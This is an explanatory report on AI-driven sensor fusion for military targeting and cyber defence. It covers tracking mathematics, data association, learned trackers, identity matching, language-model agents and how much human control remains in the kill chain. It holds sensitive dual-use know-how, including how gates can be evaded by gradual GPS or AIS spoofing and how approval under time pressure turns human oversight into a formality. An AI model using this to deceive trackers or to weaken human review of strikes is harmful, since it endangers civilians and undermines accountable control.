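# Real-time data fusion by AI in attack and defence, and how much human control to keep

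## What real-time data fusion is and where people stand in it

Real-time data fusion combines reports from several sensors or other sources, as they arrive, into one estimate better than any single source could give. Armed forces use it to follow aircraft, ships, vehicles and people. Network defenders use it to piece together an intrusion from login records, network traffic and alarms. For most of its history, outside air defence, it produced a picture for people to look at. AI software now also proposes responses, and some systems carry them out and revise them as events unfold. People disagree about how much of this a human should still have to approve, and about what they can check in the time available.

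Suppose a ground radar detects something moving north along a road at night at about 50 kilometres an hour. Four minutes later and some three kilometres up the road, a drone's camera shows a covered lorry. Meanwhile, a listening post intercepts a radio call in which a man promises "the delivery" within the hour, but the post can give only a rough direction to the transmitter. The radar gives position and speed but doesn't identify what is moving. The video shows a lorry but not its load, and the call suggests a purpose but barely a location. If all three reports concern the same vehicle, it may be carrying rockets to a launcher. It is just as possible that the radar and the drone detected different lorries and that the call was about cement for a farmer.

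Correlation, which engineers also call data association, means deciding whether the reports belong together. (It is unrelated to the statistical coefficient of the same name.) In the next step, fusion proper, the system computes one estimate from the reports it has matched. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for the US military laboratories, separates association from correlation. Association defines and calculates a measure of closeness between reports and objects, and correlation uses that measure to decide which report goes with which object. The lexicon also defines data fusion more broadly than everyday usage does, including both correlation and the assessment of situations and threats.

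The distinction matters because even good fusion cannot correct bad correlation. Suppose two lorries are a kilometre apart and the software receives one report of each, both equally precise. If it treats them as reports of the same vehicle, it will show one lorry halfway between the two, on an empty stretch of road. Standard formulas will also reduce the stated uncertainty, because they count two reports as more evidence than one. The opposite mistake, failing to match two reports of the same lorry, makes one vehicle appear as two.

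### The levels of fusion

The field is usually described using a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US Defense Department committee that oversaw military research. The JDL set up a data fusion group in 1985, as White recounts in *Data Fusion Group Perspective*, and the group produced the model later in the decade. It did so because engineers were confused about what the parts of a fusion process were, according to Llinas, Bowman and colleagues in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004). The original model had four levels, and a revision in the late 1990s added a "level 0" below them.

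| Level | What the system works out | In the case of the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Signals | Features within the raw data of one sensor | A moving echo stands out from the clutter of the ground |
| 1. Objects | Position, movement and identity of a single thing | One lorry, heading north at 50 km/h |
| 2. Situation | Relations among things | The lorry supplies a rocket battery, whose crew made the call |
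| 3. Threat, or impact | Consequences for one's own forces and aims | The battery could fire on a base within the hour |
| 4. Adjustment of the system's own sensing | Where to point which sensor next | The drone leaves its route and follows the lorry |

Later writers added a fifth level for the human user. Llinas and colleagues stressed that the levels need not run in numerical order. A system can assess a threat directly from a single object, and information also flows from higher levels to lower ones. If the software estimates that a rocket battery lies ahead (level 2), it may be more likely to classify a blurred shape as a military lorry (level 1), which in turn raises the estimated likelihood of a battery. They warned that such feedback makes it hard to keep the levels consistent and needs a rule for when to stop.

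AI was first used at the lowest level of data fusion. Neural networks trained on large sets of examples now recognise vehicles, aircraft and weapons in live video, and similar networks analyse radar, sound and intercepted speech. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Image models pick out objects, language software searches the text for people, places and intentions, and users can ask questions in plain English. Much of what the public knows about the product comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to echo the company's marketing.

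The recent change is at levels 2 and 3. In 2004 Llinas and colleagues described these higher levels, which require reasoning and inference, as especially hard to automate. Large language models have made it practical to try, because much of the material is text, such as reports, orders, chat messages and transcripts. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says this will happen "within seconds". Such an agent is a language model that plans steps, calls software tools, reads the results and continues until it determines that the goal is met. In the announcement, the Pentagon sets out its hopes for the project and promises testing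 during development and fielding, but gives no figures on how often the options are sound.

Level 4 is less clear. Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML*, proposed using reinforcement learning for it, a method in which software learns by trial and reward which actions work best. Their paper is a research outline and does not show that the method has been used in the field. Language models have not taken over the fast calculations of tracking either. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, questioned at length, eventually answered that other software and human professionals handle real-time analysis best. A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence, but the division of labour is sensible because a radar track needs a new calculation every few seconds, and conventional filters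 do that predictably and with little computing power.

Mistakes also become harder to correct at higher levels of fusion. Another look through the camera can correct a wrong position, but no sensor measures intent. Often the only way to test a predicted attack is to wait for it, which is dangerous if the prediction is right.

### From picture to action

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster forces its opponent to respond to a situation that has already passed. According to Wood and colleagues, software helps with observing and orienting by analysing raw intelligence and building a coherent picture from it, and with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action.

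The kill chain describes the same process in terms of what happens to the target. US doctrine commonly divides it into six steps: find, fix (establish the location), track, target (choose the weapon and obtain approval), engage (strike), and assess the result. The assessment informs the next search, so the chain is a loop too.

When one step in a process gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose that finding and preparing a target takes ten hours and a commander's review takes five minutes. The review is then less than one per cent of the total, so there is little reason to shorten it. If software cuts the ten hours to ten seconds, the same five minutes become about 97 per cent of the total, and anyone who wants more speed has to look for it in the review.

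### Why armed forces want speed

Satellites, drones and radars collect more data than analysts can view, and what analysts do receive often sits in systems that cannot exchange data. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found that US air planners still coordinate target lists largely through spreadsheets and slides during a 72-hour planning cycle, and that headquarters end up with different versions. They concluded that the main obstacle to using AI in such work is getting access to the data, more than writing the software. Militaries also fear that a rival will act first. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) asserts that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy estimates neither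 risk, but it requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy and how short their operational cycles become.

Chinese military writers have reasoned in a similar way for years. They expect mechanised warfare to give way to "informationized" warfare, built on networks and precision weapons, and then to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes command as well as weapons. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Elsa Kania, an American scholar who studied Chinese-language military publications for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found strategists in the People's Liberation Army who anticipated what they called a "singularity", a point at which human thought could no longer keep up with machine-driven combat.

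Fusion is central to this thinking. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power described a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American system of operations so that joint forces could strike them. This is a rival's interpretation of Chinese doctrine, and doctrine is a poor guide to what works. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention only Chinese "experimentation" with decision-support software. But a government's beliefs about the other side's speed can influence what it buys even if they are inaccurate.

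### In, on and out of the loop

In this report, a system is adaptive if it changes its plans, sensor tasks or responses based on results, without a new human instruction. In the simplest case, an old technique that White's glossary calls "cueing", a wide-area sensor detects something roughly and a more precise sensor then concentrates on it. Software that redirects the drone towards the lorry unprompted is adaptive, and few people would object to it. More people would object if the first strike missed and the software picked a second weapon and a new aiming point by itself. A fixed program can adapt without learning, that is, without altering its own model, and a system that learns only between missions may follow its plan rigidly during each one.

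*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, helped to make three phrases standard for describing the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person has approved the particular action, such as a strike on a specific lorry. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. People have still built the system, switched it on and set its limits, but nobody judges the individual case. A supervisor can also fall out of the loop unintentionally, if the action is over before a person could react.

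A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions for a person to accept or reject, so it counts as having a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon system, in the plain sense, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, though governments differ over the legal wording. Wood and colleagues want debates to distinguish between such systems, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. Agent Network is officially a decision-support system, as the Department of War states that it does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

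The boundary blurs when we look at what the software and the person each contribute. Software may have found the lorry, joined the three reports, labelled the result a threat and proposed a battery to fire. Once a person approves, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for fusing intelligence and managing targets, can send the target data and the fire order to the artillery automatically. An officer with ten minutes to decide can open the drone video, ask what ties the radio call to this vehicle, and refuse. If she has ten seconds, she can only read the label, and although she is still in the loop, the machine has in effect selected the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true,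 but the human decision is a weaker check if that speed leaves little time to examine the evidence.

Requiring the officer's consent is a real safeguard even when she approves hurriedly. If she is distracted or loses her connection, a system that needs her consent does not fire, whereas one that she only supervises does. But this safeguard is easy to remove. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically whenever their operators selected that mode, so a setting determined whether the same machine needed consent or only supervision.

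An essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University describes this type of AI as "structuring human judgment at speed" and argues that ethical and legal limits work better when built into the interface and command workflow than as occasional outside review. A minimum viewing time before the approval button responds would be one such limit, though it would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

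## How reports from many sensors become one track

The officer who must approve a strike on the lorry sees it as a symbol on a map. The symbol represents a track, which is the system's running estimate of one object's position and movement, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Whenever a sensor reports, the software converts the report to a common time and coordinate system, predicts where each known object should be at that time, rules out implausible matches, assigns the report to one track or to none, and updates any matching track. It also decides when to start and drop tracks. Most of the mathematics is decades old and works well when its assumptions hold, but the symbol on the map usually looks the same even when they don't.

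### Aligning clocks and coordinates

A radar measures distance and direction from its own antenna, and a camera measures angles from its own lens. To compare the two, the software needs each sensor's position and orientation and the time of each measurement. The effect of a small error in orientation grows with distance. If a radar's recorded orientation is wrong by one degree, an aircraft 50 kilometres away appears almost 900 metres to one side of its true position.

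A sensor report describes the world at the time of measurement, which may be well before the report arrives. If a report on an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second spends four seconds on a data link, the aircraft has flown another kilometre by the time it arrives. The software therefore keeps a short history of its estimates. When a late report arrives, the software goes back to the time of measurement, inserts the report, and recomputes all later estimates. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (2025) describes a system that works this way. If a report has a later time stamp than the main sensor's latest one, the system predicts forward to that time before adding the report.

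Sensors can also lose their alignment over time. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that heat, wear and even a firmware update can shift a sensor's calibration. As remedies, they say engineers can either increase the error that the system assumes for the sensor, which is safe but loses some of its precision, or have the software estimate the misalignment along with the objects. The software can do this because a misaligned sensor displaces everything it observes in a consistent pattern, whereas real objects move in different ways.

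### Predicting and gating

Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, which the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter stores a best estimate and a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. (With ordinary bell-curve errors, about two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the truth.) For an aircraft flying along a straight line at a known speed, the prediction step is:

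x′ = x + v Δt

P′ = P + Q

x is the last estimate of the aircraft's position, v its speed, Δt the time since that estimate, and x′ the predicted position. P is the variance of the last estimate and P′ the variance of the prediction. Q is extra variance to allow for anything the aircraft may have done since, such as slowing or turning. Suppose the last estimate was 20,000 metres with a standard deviation of 60 metres, so P is 3,600. The aircraft flies at 200 metres per second, five seconds have passed, and Q is 6,400. The filter then predicts 21,000 metres with a variance of 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100 metres. Uncertainty always grows in this step, and it keeps growing if no report arrives.

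Real filters use matrices instead of single numbers to estimate speed as well as position, even when the sensor measures only position. If the aircraft keeps appearing ahead of its predicted position, the filter raises its speed estimate.

Next comes gating, which excludes reports that lie too far from the prediction. If z is the reported position and R the variance of the sensor's error, the software computes a scaled distance:

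d² = (z − x′)² / (P′ + R)

For a radar with a standard deviation of 100 metres, P′ + R is 20,000. A report 300 metres from the prediction then has a d² of 4.5. A limit of about 10.8 would admit 99.9 per cent of the aircraft's genuine reports and exclude any report more than 465 metres from the prediction. In two dimensions, the limit must be 13.8 to admit the same percentage.

Widening the gate lets in more true reports but also more false ones. The gate's width also depends on the system's estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is too small, the software discards reports that would correct the track. Timing errors can do similar harm. In 1991, timing drift put a Patriot battery's gate in the wrong place, and the battery failed to engage an incoming Scud.

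### Two aircraft whose paths cross

Gating often leaves more than one candidate report for a track. Suppose aircraft A and B are crossing, and on one radar scan the software predicts A at 0 metres and B at 100 metres along a north–south line. Two reports arrive, one at 40 metres and one at 70. The combined standard deviation of prediction and report is 100 metres, so either report could easily belong to either aircraft.

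Nearest-neighbour assignment, in its usual "global" form, pairs reports with tracks so that the total scaled distance is smallest. It assigns the report at 40 metres to A and the one at 70 to B. If both reports are genuine, the probability that this pairing is right is about 57 per cent, but the software treats it as certain. If the pairing is wrong, A's track may follow aircraft B from then on, because no later step rechecks the pairing.

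Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) averages the reports instead of choosing between them. It updates A with a blend of 57 per cent of the first report and 43 per cent of the second, at about 53 metres. B's blend is at about 57 metres. The blends reflect the uncertainty fairly, but they pull both tracks towards the same point. If the aircraft stay close for several looks, the tracks can merge.

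Multiple-hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps both pairings as alternative histories and delays choosing between them. If both aircraft in fact flew straight on, then a few looks later the history in which they swapped places requires both to have turned sharply at the same moment, and its probability falls. The histories multiply with every look, so practical systems discard the unlikely ones and choose a pairing after a fixed number of looks. Because the choice is delayed, the person at the screen may see the system revise its answer some seconds after first showing it.

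In *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023), Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues compared JPDA and MHT in simulated encounters, including one in which objects crossed paths. They ran each encounter 1,000 times, with 300 one-second steps per run. The simulated sensor missed each object half the time and produced an average of ten false reports per look. At the crossing, JPDA's tracks merged and were slow to separate afterwards. MHT had the opposite fault: its tracks pushed each other apart.

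The second effect comes from committing to one pairing. If the software always gives the northern report to the northern track, measurement errors that swap the order of the two reports make the aircraft seem further apart than they are. Kropfreiter and colleagues derived the size of this bias for two stationary objects under the nearest-neighbour rule. By their formula, objects 100 metres apart, measured with a standard deviation of 100 metres, appear about 140 metres apart on average. When two aircraft cross paths, the bias makes the estimated tracks "bounce" off each other more often than they cross, and after a bounce each track follows the other aircraft. Waiting for more looks therefore helps most when the paths cross quickly and at a wide angle. The simulated pair stayed within two standard deviations of each other for about fifty looks.

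The same study favoured a newer method, belief propagation, which approximates JPDA's averaging by passing probabilities back and forth between tracks and reports until they settle. It gives likely pairings too much weight, which keeps the tracks apart but makes the tracker overconfident. Its clearest advantage was speed. When the number of converging objects rose from six to nine, JPDA's average computing time for 300 seconds of movement rose from 1.4 seconds to 2,953, almost ten times the duration of the movement. A few very slow runs dominate that average, and the median was 84 seconds. Belief propagation's time rose from 24 seconds to 31. Some of the researchers had helped to develop belief propagation for tracking, and all the encounters were simulated, but the steep rise in JPDA's workload comes from the number of possible pairings and would occur in any similar implementation.

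### Updating the track

Once a report has a track, the Kalman filter combines the report with the prediction:

K = P′ / (P′ + R)

x = x′ + K (z − x′)

P = (1 − K) P′

The gain, K, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the report. In the earlier example, the prediction and the radar both have a variance of 10,000, so K is one half. A report at 21,300 metres moves the estimate from 21,000 to 21,150, and the estimate's standard deviation falls from 100 metres to 71.

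Q matters because it affects the gain, K. If engineers set Q to zero, each update shrinks P, and K shrinks with it, until new reports hardly affect the estimate. The track then continues straight when the aircraft turns. If they set Q too high, the track jitters with every measurement error.

The same equations can combine measurements from two sensors. Suppose a radar puts an object at 10.0 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and a camera puts it at 10.2 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the radar's measurement is used as the prediction, K is 10,000 / (10,000 + 2,500), or 0.8. The fused estimate is 10.16 kilometres, and its standard deviation is about 45 metres, lower than that of either sensor alone. The camera gets four times the radar's weight because its variance is a quarter as large. Engineers call the inverse of the variance "information", and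 the information from independent measurements adds up.

### Starting and dropping tracks

A report that fits no track may be a new object or a false alarm. Systems commonly show a new track only after a set number of matching reports within a set number of looks. In their simulations, Kropfreiter and colleagues used eight out of sixteen for MHT and twelve out of twenty-four for JPDA, the values that worked best for each method. At one look per second, even the shorter rule takes at least eight seconds. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers about seven kilometres in that time, so missile defence has to accept less evidence for each track and more false tracks.

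Other trackers compute the probability that the object exists. If this probability is r and the sensor detects a real object with probability p, a look that produces no matching report changes r to r(1 − p) / (1 − rp). For an object that was 90 per cent likely to exist, one miss by a radar that detects 90 per cent of objects lowers the probability to 47 per cent, while a miss by a radar that detects only half lowers it to 82 per cent. The system therefore needs an estimate of p for that place and time, because hills, rain and jamming all affect p.

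Two objects that are close together from the start are especially hard to track. In one simulated encounter, the JPDA trackers started a single track for two such objects and didn't show the second until the pair separated. MHT and belief propagation found both. The simulation assumed that the sensor could always tell the two apart, which a real radar often can't.

### When one report counts twice

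The rule that information adds up holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose headquarters receives the drone's camera report twice, once directly from the drone and once from an allied unit over another network. If the software treats the second copy as a new measurement, it counts the camera's information twice. The estimate shifts slightly to 10.18 kilometres, and the stated standard deviation falls from 45 metres to about 33, although there is no new measurement. The real standard deviation rises to 46 metres because the camera now has too much weight. With ten copies, the stated standard deviation would be 16 metres and the real one 49.

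If the rules for a weapon required a target location accurate to within 40 metres, the second copy would make the track appear precise enough to qualify. This false precision would also narrow the track's gate, so the software would reject more of the reports that conflict with it.

Exact copies are easy to remove if every report carries a serial number and a time stamp. Repeated evidence is harder to remove when the allied unit has fused the camera report into its own track and passes on only that track. The track then reaches headquarters under a new number, although it includes evidence that headquarters already has. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which concerns drones that share tracks at sea, lists other sources of hidden dependence, such as overlapping views and using the same model of how objects move. For example, two trackers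 that assume straight flight will be wrong in the same direction when the aircraft turns.

The cautious remedy is covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in the 1990s. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it computes:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P (ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that gives the smallest uncertainty. The two weights sum to one, so the method never counts the information from both inputs in full. Given the fused estimate of 10.16 kilometres and the repeated camera report, the method puts all the weight on the fused estimate and correctly leaves it unchanged, with an uncertainty of 45 metres.

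*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) states that the variance given by covariance intersection is an upper bound on the true variance, and *State Estimation* (2026) notes that this holds for any choice of the weight. The guarantee assumes that each input's stated error is accurate. If a camera's error is stated as 50 metres but is really 200, the fused result will be unreliable, as it would be with any other fusion method.

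Covariance intersection loses precision when the sources really are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) says the method "buys consistency with conservatism". Had the system applied it to the original radar and camera reports, it would have kept the camera's estimate of 10.2 kilometres, with its 50-metre error, and ignored the radar. In two dimensions the method wastes less of the sensors' information. Suppose a radar is accurate to 50 metres in distance and 200 metres sideways, while a camera is accurate to 200 metres in distance and 50 metres sideways. Treating them as independent gives an accuracy of 49 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 69 metres, still far better than the 200 metres in each sensor's weaker direction.

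A sensible design uses each rule where it fits. In the maritime system, every drone runs an ordinary Kalman-type filter on its own measurements and uses covariance intersection only to combine its position estimates with those of other drones. Gammelli and colleagues also suggest exchanging the differences between reports and predictions instead of finished tracks, because these differences are closer to independent. Covariance intersection is cautious and gives larger error figures, which a commander may dislike, but smaller figures would often understate the real error.

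### What learned trackers change

The methods described so far rely on rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as that an aircraft tends to keep its speed. Learned trackers replace some or all of these rules with neural networks trained on recordings in which people have marked the true tracks. Some networks predict motion, and others estimate whether two detections show the same object. The most radical designs have no explicit motion model and represent each object as a list of learned numbers, which they update directly from the sensor data.

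Much of the public evidence comes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives through Boston and Singapore recorded with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models*, Wei, Liang and Meyer (2025) kept the statistical framework and used neural networks to improve how it predicts movement and scores matches. Their comparisons on the 150 test drives use the same detector, the network that first finds objects in the raw data. A perfect accuracy score is 100, and every missed object, false track and identity switch lowers it.

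| Detector | Tracker | Accuracy score | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalFormer3D-F (camera and lidar) | Kalman filter with one-to-one assignment | 73.9 | 824 |
| FocalFormer3D-F (camera and lidar) | Hybrid with learned parts | 77.9 | 394 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | Belief propagation without learned parts | 66.6 | 182 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | Hybrid with learned parts | 71.6 | 419 |

The hybrid was more accurate in both comparisons. It halved the identity switches in the first but more than doubled them in the second, so a user who cares most about not confusing one object with another might prefer the older method. Much of the gain in prediction came from an object's own history, with a little more from its neighbours. For cars, the mean squared error of the predicted position was about a third lower than when assuming constant speed. Adding cameras to lidar raised the hybrid's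 score on bicycles, which are hard to tell from pedestrians in laser data, from 51.1 to 62.5.

Purely learned trackers have improved but don't lead. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) presents a tracker that uses camera and lidar data together and is built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. It scored 74.7 on the same test, the best of the transformer trackers in the paper's comparison, against 76.3 for a tracker that uses a partly learned Kalman filter. On a separate set of drives, its score fell from about 76 to 64 without the front camera and to 57 without the lidar. The detector kept all its data in this test, so a real sensor failure would probably lower the score further.

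These numbers may not hold for military use. Traffic keeps to lanes and nobody in it is trying to deceive the tracker, and armed forces have few labelled recordings of how an enemy's newest missile flies. Wei and colleagues add that most purely learned trackers give no measure of their uncertainty. Without one, the software can't set a statistical gate or weigh the track properly against another sensor's, and the officer can't tell a firm position from a guess. This is a good reason to prefer hybrids. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) proposes another hybrid, in which a network discards unlikely pairings and a Kalman filter does the tracking.

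Some newer work tracks objects from the raw signal instead of the list of points that a detector normally extracts from it. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) points out that a tracker that receives only the points can't recover what the detector left out. Trackers that use the raw signal can find a faint object by combining several looks that are each too weak to count as a detection. They need far more data and computing, though, and a radar on a low-bandwidth link may not be able to send its raw signal.

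### How tracks go wrong

The oldest problem is clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves, birds, rain and the ground. Clutter is more dangerous to a track that is already uncertain. At the density of false reports in Kropfreiter and colleagues' simulations, a gate based on a standard deviation of 14 metres contains a false report about once in 26 looks. If the sensor misses the object a few times and the standard deviation grows to 60 metres, the gate contains one in about half of all looks. The software may then follow a string of false echoes away from the real object, and each update makes the track look more certain.

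A swapped track causes harm later, because any label the system has given it, such as "airliner", stays with it when it jumps to another aircraft. Accounts of how the USS Vincennes came to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 include confusion over a reused track number. Swaps aren't rare in crowded scenes. Even the best hybrid in the table made 394 switches, an average of more than two per twenty-second drive.

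Misaligned sensors can make one aircraft appear as two. If two radars place an aircraft 900 metres apart and the gate extends 465 metres to each side, the second radar's reports fall outside the gate and start a second track, so the screen shows two aircraft flying in formation. A smaller misalignment is harder to notice because the reports fall inside the gate and the software averages them. Averaging ten looks cuts a random error of 100 metres to about 32 but doesn't reduce a constant offset. Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring each sensor's average d², which should stay near 1 per dimension measured. A lasting rise means that an error is larger than the system assumes, but it doesn't show which one.

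Such checks are designed for faults, and an opponent can try to stay within their limits. In spoofing, someone transmits false signals that a receiver accepts as real. False satellite-navigation signals can make a drone miscalculate its own position and so misplace every object it reports. If the attacker shifts the position slowly, each new value stays close enough to the prediction to pass the gate. Ship reports are easier to fake, because the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the open radio standard by which vessels broadcast their name, position and course, has no built-in way to verify the sender. The Kalman equations can then give a false AIS report too much weight, because AIS positions come from satellite navigation, which is normally accurate. If the system assumes an error of 10 metres for AIS and 100 metres for a radar, it gives the AIS report 99 per cent of the weight.

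In June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa shortly before midnight on the 18th and sailing to within two nautical miles of the harbour at Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa all night. It is still unclear who was responsible, and whether they broadcast false signals or fed false data directly into the receiving network. The false positions formed a smooth and plausible voyage, so nothing in them would have led a tracker that relied on AIS alone to reject them. The webcams exposed them because the video did not depend on AIS data.

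## How a track is given an identity, and how the identification goes wrong

A track gives the position and movement of an object. The officer who must decide about the lorry also has to know whether it carries rockets or cement, which she can't learn from better radar data. Software therefore gives the track an identity by matching it with other material, such as pictures, intercepted calls, documents and past movements. The identity may be a type, such as "rocket launcher", or one particular vehicle, building or person. A wrong identity can last as long as the track, or for years in a database, because the object's movements may never show that it is wrong.

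### Images, records and links

For images, most systems use a neural network that draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a score between 0 and 1 for every type it has learned. Engineers train the network on pictures that people have labelled, and it learns whatever features distinguish the pictures under one label from those under another. If most training pictures of launchers show them on sand, sand in a new picture may raise the score for "launcher". To recognise a particular vehicle when it reappears, another kind of network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the software treats pictures with similar lists as showing the same vehicle.

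A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability only if nine in ten of the objects with that score belong to the type. Engineers call this property calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found that the image networks of the time were usually overconfident. Rescaling the scores against labelled examples helps, but the correction holds only where the type is about as common as it was in those examples.

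Written records need a different method. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory in 1969. Software based on it compares two records field by field and adds up the scores, giving more weight to an agreement if the shared value is rare. It treats a high total as a match and a low one as no match, and a clerk checks the cases in between. Suppose an intercepted call gives a surname that one per cent of a city's million inhabitants have and a year of birth that two per cent share. About 200 people will fit both. The number grows if the software also accepts variant spellings, as it must with names transliterated from Arabic or Persian.

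Movement histories are far more distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Software can also link a phone to a vehicle by comparing their movements, since two things that are repeatedly in the same places at the same times probably travel together. But this doesn't show who is carrying the phone, because people lend, share and sell their phones.

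The system stores the results as a network in which people, phones, vehicles and buildings are connected by links such as "called", "owns" or "parked at". If the phone that announced "the delivery" once called an officer in a rocket battery, the software can raise the score of the phone, its presumed owner and the lorry. Each link is a correlation decision that may be wrong. If four links are each 90 per cent reliable and fail independently, they are all correct only 66 per cent of the time. Even a chain with no errors may mean little, because a farmer who sells the officer vegetables has much the same links as a soldier.

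### What a flag is worth

How far a match should change anyone's mind depends on how rare the object is and on how often the detector is wrong about everything else. Neither appears in the score on the screen. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, combines them:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a flag if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the probability of a flag if it isn't.

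Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. A detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. Before any flag, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.02 or 47.5, which makes them 47.5 to 199, a probability of about 19 per cent. The detector flags 47 or 48 launchers and 199 other vehicles, so about four flags out of five are wrong, although it misjudges only about 2 per cent of all the vehicles.

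A second detector of the same quality can help a great deal or not at all.

| Vehicles flagged by | Launchers (average) | Others (average) | Probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
| Both, with independent errors | 45 | 4 | 92% |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 45 | 99.5 | 31% |
| Both, if the second repeats all of the first's results | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |

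Two image networks trained on the same pictures may both mistake a crane lorry for a launcher, so their agreement adds little evidence. A receiver that picks up a launcher's radio signals makes mistakes for other reasons, such as a decoy transmitter, so its agreement with a camera is much stronger evidence. The screen may still show both cases as "confirmed by two sources".

For the same reason, a fairly conducted test can mislead. If a manufacturer tests the detector on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 98 per cent of its flags will be right. On the road, where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, only 19 per cent will be. Engineers can raise that figure by requiring a higher score for a flag. A setting that finds 80 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags one other vehicle in a thousand would make about 80 per cent of flags correct, but it would miss ten of every 50 launchers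 instead of two or three. Commanders would reasonably choose different settings depending on whether they were more worried about a rocket attack or about hitting a bus.

Searching where launchers are more common also makes a flag more reliable. If one in five vehicles on the road out of a rocket depot is a launcher, a vehicle flagged once by the original detector has a 92 per cent chance of being one. This gain depends on the site still being used as a rocket depot.

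### How language-model agents combine unlike sources

Bayes' rule requires numbers, but much intelligence is written in prose. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) sketches how an agent built on a large language model would probably fuse it. The model assigns tasks to other programs and sensors. It writes a short description of the situation, such as "now tracking lorries in open country", and passes this to subprograms that convert the data to a common form, filter them and draw inferences. If the result is uncertain, the agent can task another sensor or search older reports.

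In one of Davidovic's examples, a radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker gives 38. The agent accounts for the sensors' different delays and viewing angles, and concludes that they are following the same vehicle. Older software can also match the readings using an ordinary gating test, without the hand-written rule for each pair of sensors that Davidovic believes it would need. If the radar's standard deviation is 3 miles per hour and the camera's is 5, the difference of 7 is only 1.2 combined standard deviations, so the test accepts the pair. The test also measures how closely the two readings agree.

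Another illustration makes a better case for the agent. A drone shows four vehicles, a ground patrol reports "a small convoy", and the sender of an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number of lorries. No tracking equation connects these reports. A language model can compare all three and flag the mismatch as a clue, perhaps to vehicles hidden under trees. An analyst might reason the same way, but would take longer to find the three reports.

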